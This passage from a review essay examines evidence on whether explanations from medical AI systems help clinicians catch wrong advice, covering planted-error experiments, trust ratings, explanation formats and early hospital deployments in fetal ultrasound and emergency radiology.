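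Furby and colleagues provide direct evidence that results from lay users may not apply to clinicians. Blackjack players agreed with the model more often when they corrected the features, while clinicians agreed with it less often. The researchers suggest that the clinicians treated the model as a second opinion, whereas players who were unsure of themselves followed it.

Only an experiment with clinicians can settle the question, and it would have to be much larger than the existing one. Detecting an improvement like the email study's, from 55% to 68% on cases that the model gets wrong, would take about 215 judgements of such cases per display. That figure comes from a standard calculation that treats every judgement as independent. If each clinician saw five of the model's errors, each display would need at least 43 clinicians. The 12 clinicians in the dermatology study made 36 such judgements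 in total, all of the same three photographs.

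## Experiments with wrong advice

The dermatology model's three errors were accidental. Researchers who want to know whether clinicians catch mistakes can include many more of them on purpose and show an explanation for only some of the cases. If F is the share of advice that clinicians follow, two differences matter:

effect on wrong advice = F(wrong, explained) − F(wrong, unexplained)

effect on right advice = F(right, explained) − F(right, unexplained)

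An explanation that helps clinicians tell good advice from bad should make them follow wrong advice less often without making them follow correct advice less often. If they follow both more often by the same amount, the explanation has only made the system more persuasive. Planted errors make the test less realistic, because a clinician who sees a mistake in every second case has more reason to stay alert than one who sees a mistake once a month.

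### Wrong advice without explanations

In 2021, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reported an experiment in which general practitioners received fictitious AI advice about skin lesions. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

Doctors might learn to distrust a bad AI system once they see how patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians believed that an AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After deciding whether to give each patient the drug, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.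 In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
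| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own decisions made the error harder to notice. When the drug worked, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Anyone who counted recoveries without accounting for who was treated would have thought the labels were right. Physicians with a more favourable attitude to AI were no more influenced than the rest.

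Real doctors have more than a label to go on when they assess a patient. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to a system can be sensible when a disease is unfamiliar. Their experiments had no comparison group that received the same labels from a human, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The system gave no explanations, so the experiments show only how hard wrong advice can be to unlearn.

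### Biased models with heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. In an online survey, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, not expert features. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

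| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), although a heatmap could in principle expose a biased model by highlighting parts of the X-ray that have nothing to do with pneumonia. They may have helped a little or not at all, but they clearly did not make up the whole loss.

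### Familiar findings and the 86% figure

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) used explanations much closer to expert features. Their system predicted whether a patient with COVID-19 needed hospital admission, which is a decision about care rather than a diagnosis. It used findings such as age, breathing difficulty, a blood marker of inflammation, and signs of consolidation or fluid on a chest X-ray. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each saw 10 real cases with three explanations: SHAP scores ranking the findings, a decision tree that reads as IF-THEN rules, and a Bayesian network, which links the findings by probabilities. The system was wrong in five of the cases, and the clinicians knew it would sometimes be wrong.

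The clinicians agreed with 86% of the AI's predictions on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review, reports this as 86% compliance on the deliberately misclassified cases, but the figure covers all the cases, right and wrong. The clinicians agreed in 86 of 100 judgements, so even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

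Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked. One spent longer on the patient data when the system was wrong, yet both agreed with nine of the 10 predictions, so each accepted at least four of the five errors. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience, though 10 people are too few to establish a trend.

The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused any of this. Every clinician saw the five correct predictions first, which gave the system a good record before its first mistake. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the two interviews suggested that many of these cases were borderline, so some of the agreement may have been reasonable clinical judgement. The study does show that familiar findings, ranked by a method that matched the model's output in every case,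 did not lead clinicians to reject most of the model's errors.

### More detail on breast scans

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, varied the amount of explanation. Their 28 clinicians judged breast ultrasound images in sets of 10, first alone and then with four increasingly detailed displays. The first display showed only "healthy", "benign tumour" or "malignant tumour". The second added a probability for each label, the third added the tumour's location, and the fourth marked areas of low and high confidence within that location. None of the displays included expert-defined features, such as an irregular margin.

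According to Ud Din and colleagues, the more detailed displays lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the label alone, made the system harder to understand and left trust unchanged. This is a reason not to add detail for its own sake, but it is weak evidence of automation bias. The system was right 81% of the time, so clinicians could have become less accurate by rejecting good advice as easily as by accepting bad advice. Every clinician also saw the displays in the same order and had judged 40 images before the last set, so tiredness could explain some of the decline.

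### Estimating a fetus's age

Over-reliance is harder to define when the answer is a number, because no estimate is exactly right. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) defined it by comparing the model's error with the clinician's own. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations were prototypes from training images, with heatmaps marking the matching areas, and included no named clinical features.

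If the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, the clinician should have moved towards it. Failing to do so counted as under-reliance, and moving towards a worse estimate counted as over-reliance. This rule avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it can count a perfect answer as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the clinician first says 200 and the model says 225. If the clinician then settles on 210, the rule counts this as over-reliance because the model's error of 15 days was larger than the clinician's initial error of 10.

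| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The model's estimate clearly helped, but none of the changes between the last two columns was statistically significant. These are averages, and individual clinicians varied widely. With the explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

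One of those four clinicians became less accurate while relying on the model less, not more. Once the explanations appeared, this clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. The clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so following it generally improved people's estimates on this task. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

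Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but they reported finding them helpful only afterwards. The format may have been a problem. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring structures such as the circumference of the fetal head, and several could not see why the matched images were relevant. An explanation that displayed those measurements might have suited them better, but the study did not test one.

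### Persuasion or checking?

Familiar features could make an error more persuasive, because they sound like a colleague's reasoning, or easier to catch, because clinicians can check them. A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose that clinicians who see no features overrule a share b of the system's errors. With features, they notice a false finding in a share q of the errors and overrule the diagnosis each time. The other errors look better supported than before, so clinicians overrule only b − r of them. The total share overruled is then q + (1 − q)(b − r), which is larger than b only if

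q > r / (1 − b + r)

In the melanoma study, b was 37% when dermatologists saw the diagnosis alone. If features lowered b by 10 points whenever no false finding revealed the error, clinicians would need to spot a false finding in about 14% of errors to offset the drop. That could be difficult, because a wrong diagnosis can come with entirely correct features, as in the lung-nodule example, and clinicians may miss a false finding when there is one. If they noticed one false finding in three, about 41% of errors would have to come with a false finding.

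Few experiments have measured this balance with clinicians. In the melanoma study, agreement with wrong advice rose by about five points when the criteria were shown, but this could be chance. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which six clinicians became more confident after seeing scores for named attributes along with prototypes, both when the system was right and when it was wrong. In a much larger experiment on mammograms, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with hand-designed explanations. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The review also cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians looked at heatmap-style explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

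Explanations written by a language model allow a more direct test of the persuasive effect, since they sound most like a colleague. A study of skin diagnosis in *Nature Medicine* (August 2026), led by Orson Xu, tested them on nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people trusted the explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague explanation contains little that a reader could find false, so this result fits the idea that people were responding to how the reasoning sounded. The MIT summary says wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says more cautiously that the effect faded "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The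 clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

Medical students seem less well protected against wrong advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novices to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. The trial varied whether the explanations were true but did not test the effect of presenting them as expert-defined features.

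For clinicians, the data lean towards named features making wrong advice more persuasive or having no effect, rather than helping them check it. The clearest sign that named features protect against wrong advice comes from lay people sorting emails, but the effect did not recur when other lay people classified birds. The evidence against features is also thin. Even the melanoma study, the closest test of true expert features on clinicians, included too few errors to settle the question.

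### Designs that prompt checking

Some researchers have concluded that an explanation should make clinicians think instead of reassuring them. One design, which Cabitza and colleagues call "judicial", showed 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single prediction with its justification. Ud Din and colleagues report that this made the clinicians' diagnoses more accurate and their trust better matched to the system's correctness. The explanations were contrasting arguments rather than lists of expert features, but expert features would suit the format well. A bottleneck model with a linear predictor already calculates which findings raise the probability of melanoma and which lower it, so a developer could display the two groups side by side.

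Another design by Cabitza's group shows clinicians similar past cases instead of a ready-made justification and leaves them to draw the comparison. The group calls this "frictional" AI because it deliberately adds effort. Accuracy among 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, mainly because specialists improved. The review attributes the gain to comparing cases requiring active reasoning, whereas a heatmap can be viewed passively. That is plausible, but a gain of about two points among 16 clinicians needs to be replicated.

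The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the *Nature Medicine* study relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. A hospital could therefore require clinicians to record a first diagnosis before seeing the software's. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that a format that takes longer to read could also encourage thought. Their two interviewees spent an average of over 30 seconds on each decision tree and 17 seconds on the SHAP scores. Both still accepted nearly all the errors, but they saw every format together, so the study can't show how the trees alone would have affected them.

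The drawback of extra caution is that clinicians also reject good advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. The AI was wrong about one scan in five. Its explanations were annotations on the scan showing where it had found something, not expert-defined features. Rejecting correct advice did more damage overall than accepting wrong advice. When the annotated advice was accurate, clinicians had 84% higher odds of a correct diagnosis than without AI, but that comparison combines the effect of the annotations with that of the AI's answer.

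The result partly reflects the numbers, since there was four times as much right advice to reject as wrong advice to accept. Suppose a prompt to check makes clinicians overrule an extra share x of a system's errors but also reject an extra share z of its correct answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis and a system that is right with probability p, accuracy improves only if

(1 − p)x > pz

With the trial's system, x would have to be more than four times z. With a system that is right 98% of the time, x would have to be more than 49 times z. A prompt that made clinicians reject just 1% more of that system's correct advice would therefore have to expose almost half of its errors to be worthwhile.

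## What clinicians say, and what the reviews find

Few studies of explained medical AI analyze right and wrong advice separately. Researchers much more often ask clinicians what they think of the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explained AI on medical images, and found 51. Only six used concept-based explanations, the category closest to expert features, while 37 used attribution methods such as heatmaps and SHAP. The table shows the direction of the results for studies that explicitly measured an outcome. "Safety" here means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions.

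| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians rated explanations favorably, but the explanations did much less well on safety. Six studies are very few, however, and the two negative ones are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues had no comparison without explanations, and in the breast ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, clinicians may have lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. Both positive results came from Cabitza's group, whose "judicial" and "frictional" designs were meant to make clinicians think.

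Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations support clinicians' judgement without the complacency that heatmaps can cause. For concept-based explanations, they cite a study with five gastroenterologists and the evaluation of fetal ultrasound in six hospitals, but they classify neither as assessing safety. In the safety study closest to expert features, named attributes raised six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss that study as evidence against attribution methods.

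Their comparison of prostate MRI studies gives better support for concept-based explanations. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations for the same kind of task reported better understanding and trust. That study also found positive results for PI-RADS scoring accuracy. The two groups used different systems, so the concepts may not explain the difference.

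### Why the counts are not effect sizes

A count of 24 positive studies out of 33 doesn't show how much trust rose. Each study counts once, whether trust went up by a tenth of a point or by two points, and whether 5 clinicians took part or 97.

Counting significant results can also hide a real benefit. If an explanation does improve diagnosis, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the improvement, about 10 of 34 studies would report a significant gain. A reader of the table might then conclude that explanations usually fail. Selective publication has the opposite effect, because a table can contain mostly positive results if teams don't publish the studies that found no gain.

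Some positive results don't measure the effect of an explanation. In 20 of the studies, clinicians rated explanations without a formal comparison condition. For example, a survey of 97 clinicians found high trust in AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps but didn't measure trust without them, so it can't show whether the heatmaps raised trust.

Other studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI. Ud Din and colleagues list one of these among the results in favour of explanations. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with the AI's predictions and heatmaps. Nearly all of the gain came from the predictions, which alone raised accuracy to 87.7%. The heatmaps added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind they prompted were wrong.

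Ud Din and colleagues judged that the studies differed too much in their tasks, explanations and outcome measures for a meta-analysis, which would have estimated an average effect and given larger studies more weight. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians. The team rated 31 studies as at high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. (These add up to 52, so one study seems to have been counted twice.) They rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, however well designed it was, so the rating partly reflects study size.

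The study that Ud Din and colleagues consider the most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to different types of explanation. They were not experts, but they appear to be among the 861 "clinicians" in the review.

### What a trust rating measures

In a 2024 review, Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations had mixed effects on clinicians' trust. According to Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, explanations could increase trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but could have no effect or reduce it when they were confusing, mentally demanding or badly matched to the task. HTN's *Systematic review identifies eight key themes influencing healthcare workers’ trust* describes a separate review, which covered 27 studies from 2020 to 2024 and identified themes including explainability,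 training and staff involvement in design. These themes show what matters to health workers but not how much each one changes their trust.

Studies also use very different questions to measure trust, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many of them. Some studies asked whether participants trusted the AI. One asked whether the explanation added to their trust, a wording that encourages people to say yes. Another, also listed under trust, asked whether the system was confusing, but a clinician could find a system clear and still not trust it.

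Vignette studies, in which participants respond to a described situation, can separate the influences on trust more clearly. In a 2026 vignette study of 275 Spanish health professionals, explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with 0.10 for stated accuracy. Such comparisons depend on the levels researchers choose, since raising accuracy from 90% to 92% should matter less than raising it from 60% to 95%. Professionals may also discount an accuracy figure they can't check. But if the result holds for real systems, developers could raise trust ratings more by adding an explanation than by making the diagnoses more accurate.

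Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. They still wanted explanations in every clinical context, to support their own reasoning. Doctors who used AI to triage chest X-rays in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* also wanted evidence of validation, and one asked for the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

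These answers don't necessarily contradict the vignette study, because an accuracy figure in a vignette is not the same as a clinical trial, and people may not know what influences them. Someone who ranks validation first in a questionnaire may still respond more strongly to a plausible explanation on the screen.

Other studies found little connection between explanations and trust. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each rated one of three scenarios. Average ratings of explainability ranged from 3.92 to 4.54, but ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly, though the study could detect only fairly large differences. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports nearly equal trust in its medical experiment, 4.27 out of 7 with explanations and 4.07 without. Yet the paper's main finding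 is that explanations improved performance, so trust ratings can miss the benefit of explanations as well as exaggerate it.

For catching errors, clinicians' average trust rating matters less than whether they trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. An explanation that adds 0.63 points to trust in both cases doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians trusted the system equally whether it had strong evidence or none. Raising average trust can still be worthwhile when clinicians ignore a system that is more accurate than they are, as some sonographers did when estimating fetal age. The benefit of more trust therefore depends on how accurate the system is compared with its users.

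### Pathologists rate five heatmaps

Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked 15 pathologists at a hospital in Augsburg, Germany, to rate five ways of explaining Gleason grades. All five produce heatmaps, and none uses pathologists' own terms, such as "poorly formed glands". Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlight broad regions, and the other three mark fine detail. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of 10 slides.

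The pathologists preferred Grad-CAM++. Its average score for being transparent and understandable was 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for the lowest-rated method, and it came first in 66% of the rankings. In 36 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologist agreed that the explanations made the AI easier to understand, and in 27 that they made it more trustworthy. Manz and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve acceptance, but every pathologist saw explanations, so the study did not measure acceptance without them. The team had also chosen slides that the AI generally graded accurately, so the ratings show how pathologists feel about explanations of mostly correct grades.

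Another reason for caution is that Grad-CAM came second despite a display error. For each method, the pathologists could see one heatmap for the AI's overall attention and another for each Gleason pattern. During the evaluation, Manz and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM's overall heatmap was inverted, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least to the network. The pathologists mostly preferred Grad-CAM's pattern-specific heatmaps, which may explain its good rating.

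Colour was also a problem because some heatmaps used red to mean "most important to the AI", while the pathologists associated it with malignancy. They also found it hard to distinguish the AI's grade from the explanation for it. Written findings would avoid the colour problem, but we can't tell from this study whether pathologists would prefer them.

### When clinicians want an explanation

Interviews can reveal details that an average rating can't show, such as when clinicians would read an explanation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The clinicians wanted explanations mainly for complex patients and difficult decisions. One nurse said that a suggestion about which bed to use needs little justification compared with a diagnosis of pneumonia,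 which could be confused with another lung disease. Some thought that junior staff needed explanations most. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and become less important as clinicians see how well it performs.

The intensive-care staff also wanted information they could act on. They preferred trends in breathing rate or blood pressure to routine facts such as length of stay. One nurse said length of stay added little because everyone knows that long stays bring complications. Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found a similar priority among the clinicians, who wanted to know how to use a result in their work. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures.

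Kelly and colleagues tested a model with five Danish psychologists. It helps assign patients to treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The model is built around questionnaire scores, which the psychologists already knew. It combines the answers to each standard questionnaire into one score, then predicts the treatment from those scores and some facts about the patient. This is close to a concept bottleneck, although the patient facts bypass the scores. The model learns its own weight for each question, so its depression score may not match the total a psychologist would calculate from the same answers.

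The psychologists liked seeing which scores counted for and against a prediction. In one invented case, all the questionnaire scores were low, and several psychologists missed that the patient had reported a phobia until the model's output drew their attention to it. "Didn't see that," one said. The display helped them catch their own oversight, a benefit that studies of wrong advice don't measure.

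All five psychologists missed having the patient's own words, which the model did not use. One would let the model approve patients for an interview but not reject them. Another was coming to trust the model more because "I agree with it, or it agrees with me." The same psychologist recognised that agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, since the psychologist and the model might both be wrong.

### The same blood tests in three formats

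Familiar features alone do not make an explanation useful. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart specialists and other professionals three explanations of the same prediction, that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse. All three explanations used laboratory values that the participants routinely interpret, so they differed mainly in format.

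| Format | Average rank (1 is best) | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart of each value's influence | 1.26 | Unfamiliar units |
| Table of changes that would alter the predicted risk | 2.20 | Too many numbers |
| IF-THEN rule with two values | 2.53 | Too simple |

Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first because they could read it quickly. Seven of them were unsure at some point what its values meant. Ten found the two-value rule superficial, and one said, "I don't need the AI to restate it."

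The table of changes, known as a counterfactual explanation, lists hypothetical values that would lower the model's prediction, and a doctor could mistake them for treatment targets. One cardiologist warned that a colleague might give a transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment, and pointed out that a suggested sodium level would be "incompatible with life". The model had learned how blood values correlate with heart failure, but not what happens when a doctor changes one of them.

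Rules did better in Bangladesh, where 14 clinicians judged explanations of risk in pregnancy for *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026). In each of the first two cases, eleven preferred SHAP combined with "fuzzy" rules, which use gradual cutoffs instead of sharp ones. Eight preferred the combination in the third, more complex case. All 14 had less than five years' experience, whereas most of the German participants had more than a decade. Less experienced clinicians may value a rule that a senior cardiologist finds obvious. The rules were also paired with SHAP, and eight of the German participants wanted a combination of formats too.

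### Two explanations of one prediction

Different methods can explain the same prediction in different ways. Rahman and colleagues showed their participants two such cases, both from a model that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second method's three factors did not include it. For the other patient, both methods included that vital sign but ranked it differently.

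The clinicians were largely untroubled. Several said that different evidence can lead to the same decision, and that they would examine the patient after an alert anyway. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". A senior doctor preferred the second method for one patient because it fitted what the doctor already believed.

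This is sensible at the bedside, where the patient's condition matters more than the model's calculation, but clinicians therefore can't be relied on to notice an unfaithful explanation. If two methods disagree about the most important factor, a clinician who picks the more plausible explanation learns only which one matches their own reasoning, and the other may be closer to the model's calculation. Twelve of the 14 participants linked their trust to whether an explanation matched their own reasoning.

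Because both warnings in the exercise were correct, the interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would have led anyone to doubt a false alarm, which is when a conflict would be most useful.

### More confidence, the same accuracy

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and performance. Their system, AICare, predicts risks for patients with end-stage kidney disease and the risk of premature birth in pregnant women. It charts how a patient's risk has changed, ranks the clinical measurements that most influenced the prediction, compares the patient with others, and adds a recommendation written by a language model. Clinicians can click on a measurement to see its history.

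Sixteen clinicians each worked with AICare and in a baseline condition, in an order that varied between clinicians. With AICare, they found the work less demanding (P = 0.023) and were more confident in their diagnoses (P = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same. The extra confidence may be harmless if they had been too hesitant before, but otherwise they became surer while making about as many mistakes. The sample is too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy, and the study can't separate the effect of the ranked measurements from that of the rest of the display.

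Senior clinicians using AICare explored the data more than juniors did, tried to challenge the AI's reasoning, and took slightly longer. Juniors interacted with the system less and used it mainly to organise their analysis. They did less of the checking that might expose an error, although some of the Australian intensive-care staff had expected junior colleagues to need explanations most.

Clinicians can also like an explanation format and still perform poorly. SHAP was the favourite in both the German interviews and the COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues, but clinicians in the COVID-19 study still accepted most of the wrong predictions. The German participants saw only one prediction and never had to decide whether it was wrong. SHAP's popularity is therefore not evidence that it helps people spot errors.

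Clinicians can even misjudge whether they have understood an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding. In the German interviews, 12 of the 15 participants said that the table of hypothetical changes helped them understand the prediction, but six had at first misread its rows as measurements taken over time, so at least three did both. The interviewers were there to correct them, but a cardiologist reading the same table on a ward could conclude that the patient was already getting better.

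## Hospital use, approved products and the rules on transparency

Few studies have examined explainable AI in hospital use. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies and classed only four as prospective clinical deployments. None of the 51 measured patients' outcomes or checked whether clinicians became better at judging a system's advice over time. One of the four, a Danish evaluation of fetal ultrasound, used expert features, and another, a deployment in Californian emergency departments, used heatmaps. The review presents the Danish study as promising and the Californian one as a failure to change behaviour, but the original papers don't support such a clear contrast.

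### Fetal growth scans in Denmark

In late pregnancy, clinicians estimate a fetus's weight from ultrasound measurements of its head, abdomen and thigh bone (femur). They must take each measurement on a "standard plane", a view that international guidelines define by what must be visible and how it must appear. A tilted view distorts the measurement. If the abdomen were a cylinder, tilting the view by 20 degrees would lengthen one diameter by about 6%.

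*Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a system that checks these views. The system outlines the anatomical landmarks in an image, then rates expert features such as symmetry, magnification, the visual quality of each structure, and whether a clinician could place the measuring marks correctly. A small network uses only these ratings to decide which plane the image shows and whether it meets the standard. The features come from the guidelines. For example, according to *Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022), which describes the original design, an image must meet four criteria to count as a standard femur plane.

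The displayed features therefore determine the result, as in other bottleneck models, but the result is a judgement about the image, not a diagnosis. A clinician who learns that the magnification is too low can adjust the scan immediately, but a dermatologist can't do anything comparable about a mole's irregular border.

The system classified 96.3% of test images correctly, but almost two-thirds of the images in the dataset were unrelated views from earlier in pregnancy, such as the spine or the placenta, which it recognised almost perfectly. If the test set had the same mix, accuracy on the growth-scan images was about 90%. The system also accepted images as standard head planes too readily, since 43% of those it accepted were not.

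Bashir and colleagues then recorded 100 new growth scans at two hospitals and had the system pick the best frame for each plane. Thirty-six specialists compared these frames with the images clinicians had chosen during the scans, without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's image in 22.8% of votes and the clinician's in 24.5%, and rated the two equal in the rest. For the femur, the clinicians' images met the guidelines significantly more often. Two experts who checked the system's output on 120 images agreed with its outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its explanations in 74.2%.

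### What the 46 clinicians rated

The best-known result comes from 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who looked at 12 stored images, some good and some poor, alongside the system's outlines and explanations. For each image they marked the outlines and the explanations as useful, not useful or neither. The table shows the share of "useful" votes.

| Clinicians | Outlines | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
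| 14 experts (fetal medicine specialists and sonographers) | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| 18 obstetricians | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| 14 trainees | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All 46 | 72.4% | 75.0% |

Trainees have the most to learn about standard planes, yet they found the explanations least useful. Bashir and colleagues point out that liking feedback does not necessarily mean benefiting from it. Clinicians also gave lower ratings when the image was poor, which is when they most need advice on improving it. The system may have made more mistakes on poor images, or clinicians may have found them harder to interpret.

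The study did not test whether diagnoses improved. Bashir and colleagues state that they did not assess how the system affected the quality of clinicians' scans or clinical outcomes. The 46 clinicians had volunteered to take part, were not scanning anyone when they gave their ratings, and saw no version of the system without explanations. They also couldn't correct a feature they disagreed with. The evaluation was "prospective" only in that the team recorded new scans for it, so Ud Din and colleagues overstate it when they call it clinical deployment.

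Live use would add a problem that does not arise with stored images. The picture changes constantly as the probe and the fetus move, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* warns that a heatmap that looks plausible on one frame may change on the next. Named features could change in the same way. Bashir and colleagues averaged the system's confidence over ten frames before choosing an image, but a clinician who sees "symmetry: good" switch on and off might stop reading it.

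Even so, this evaluation went further than most in its field. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that identifies fetal planes. Sixty-three included some form of explanation, but only six used concept-based methods and only four reported evidence from users that explanations improved their decisions or helped them judge when to trust the system.

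### Heatmaps in two emergency departments

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) studied physicians who were treating real patients. In March 2020, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began showing an AI overlay beside each chest X-ray. Over the following weeks, research assistants asked 45 physicians three short questions about the overlay, covering 202 X-rays in total.

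In the original paper, physicians said in 41 of the 202 responses (20%) that the overlay had contributed to a medical decision. They could name more than one kind of decision per response. Ud Din and colleagues give a different account of the paper, saying that the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

| Decision that the overlay contributed to | Responses |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
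| Further tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the emergency department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The effect on the final diagnosis was small, at 6 of 202 cases, but some of the other decisions could also lead to a diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the overlay, and some of those tests were positive. Others said it had shown them faint abnormalities they had missed.

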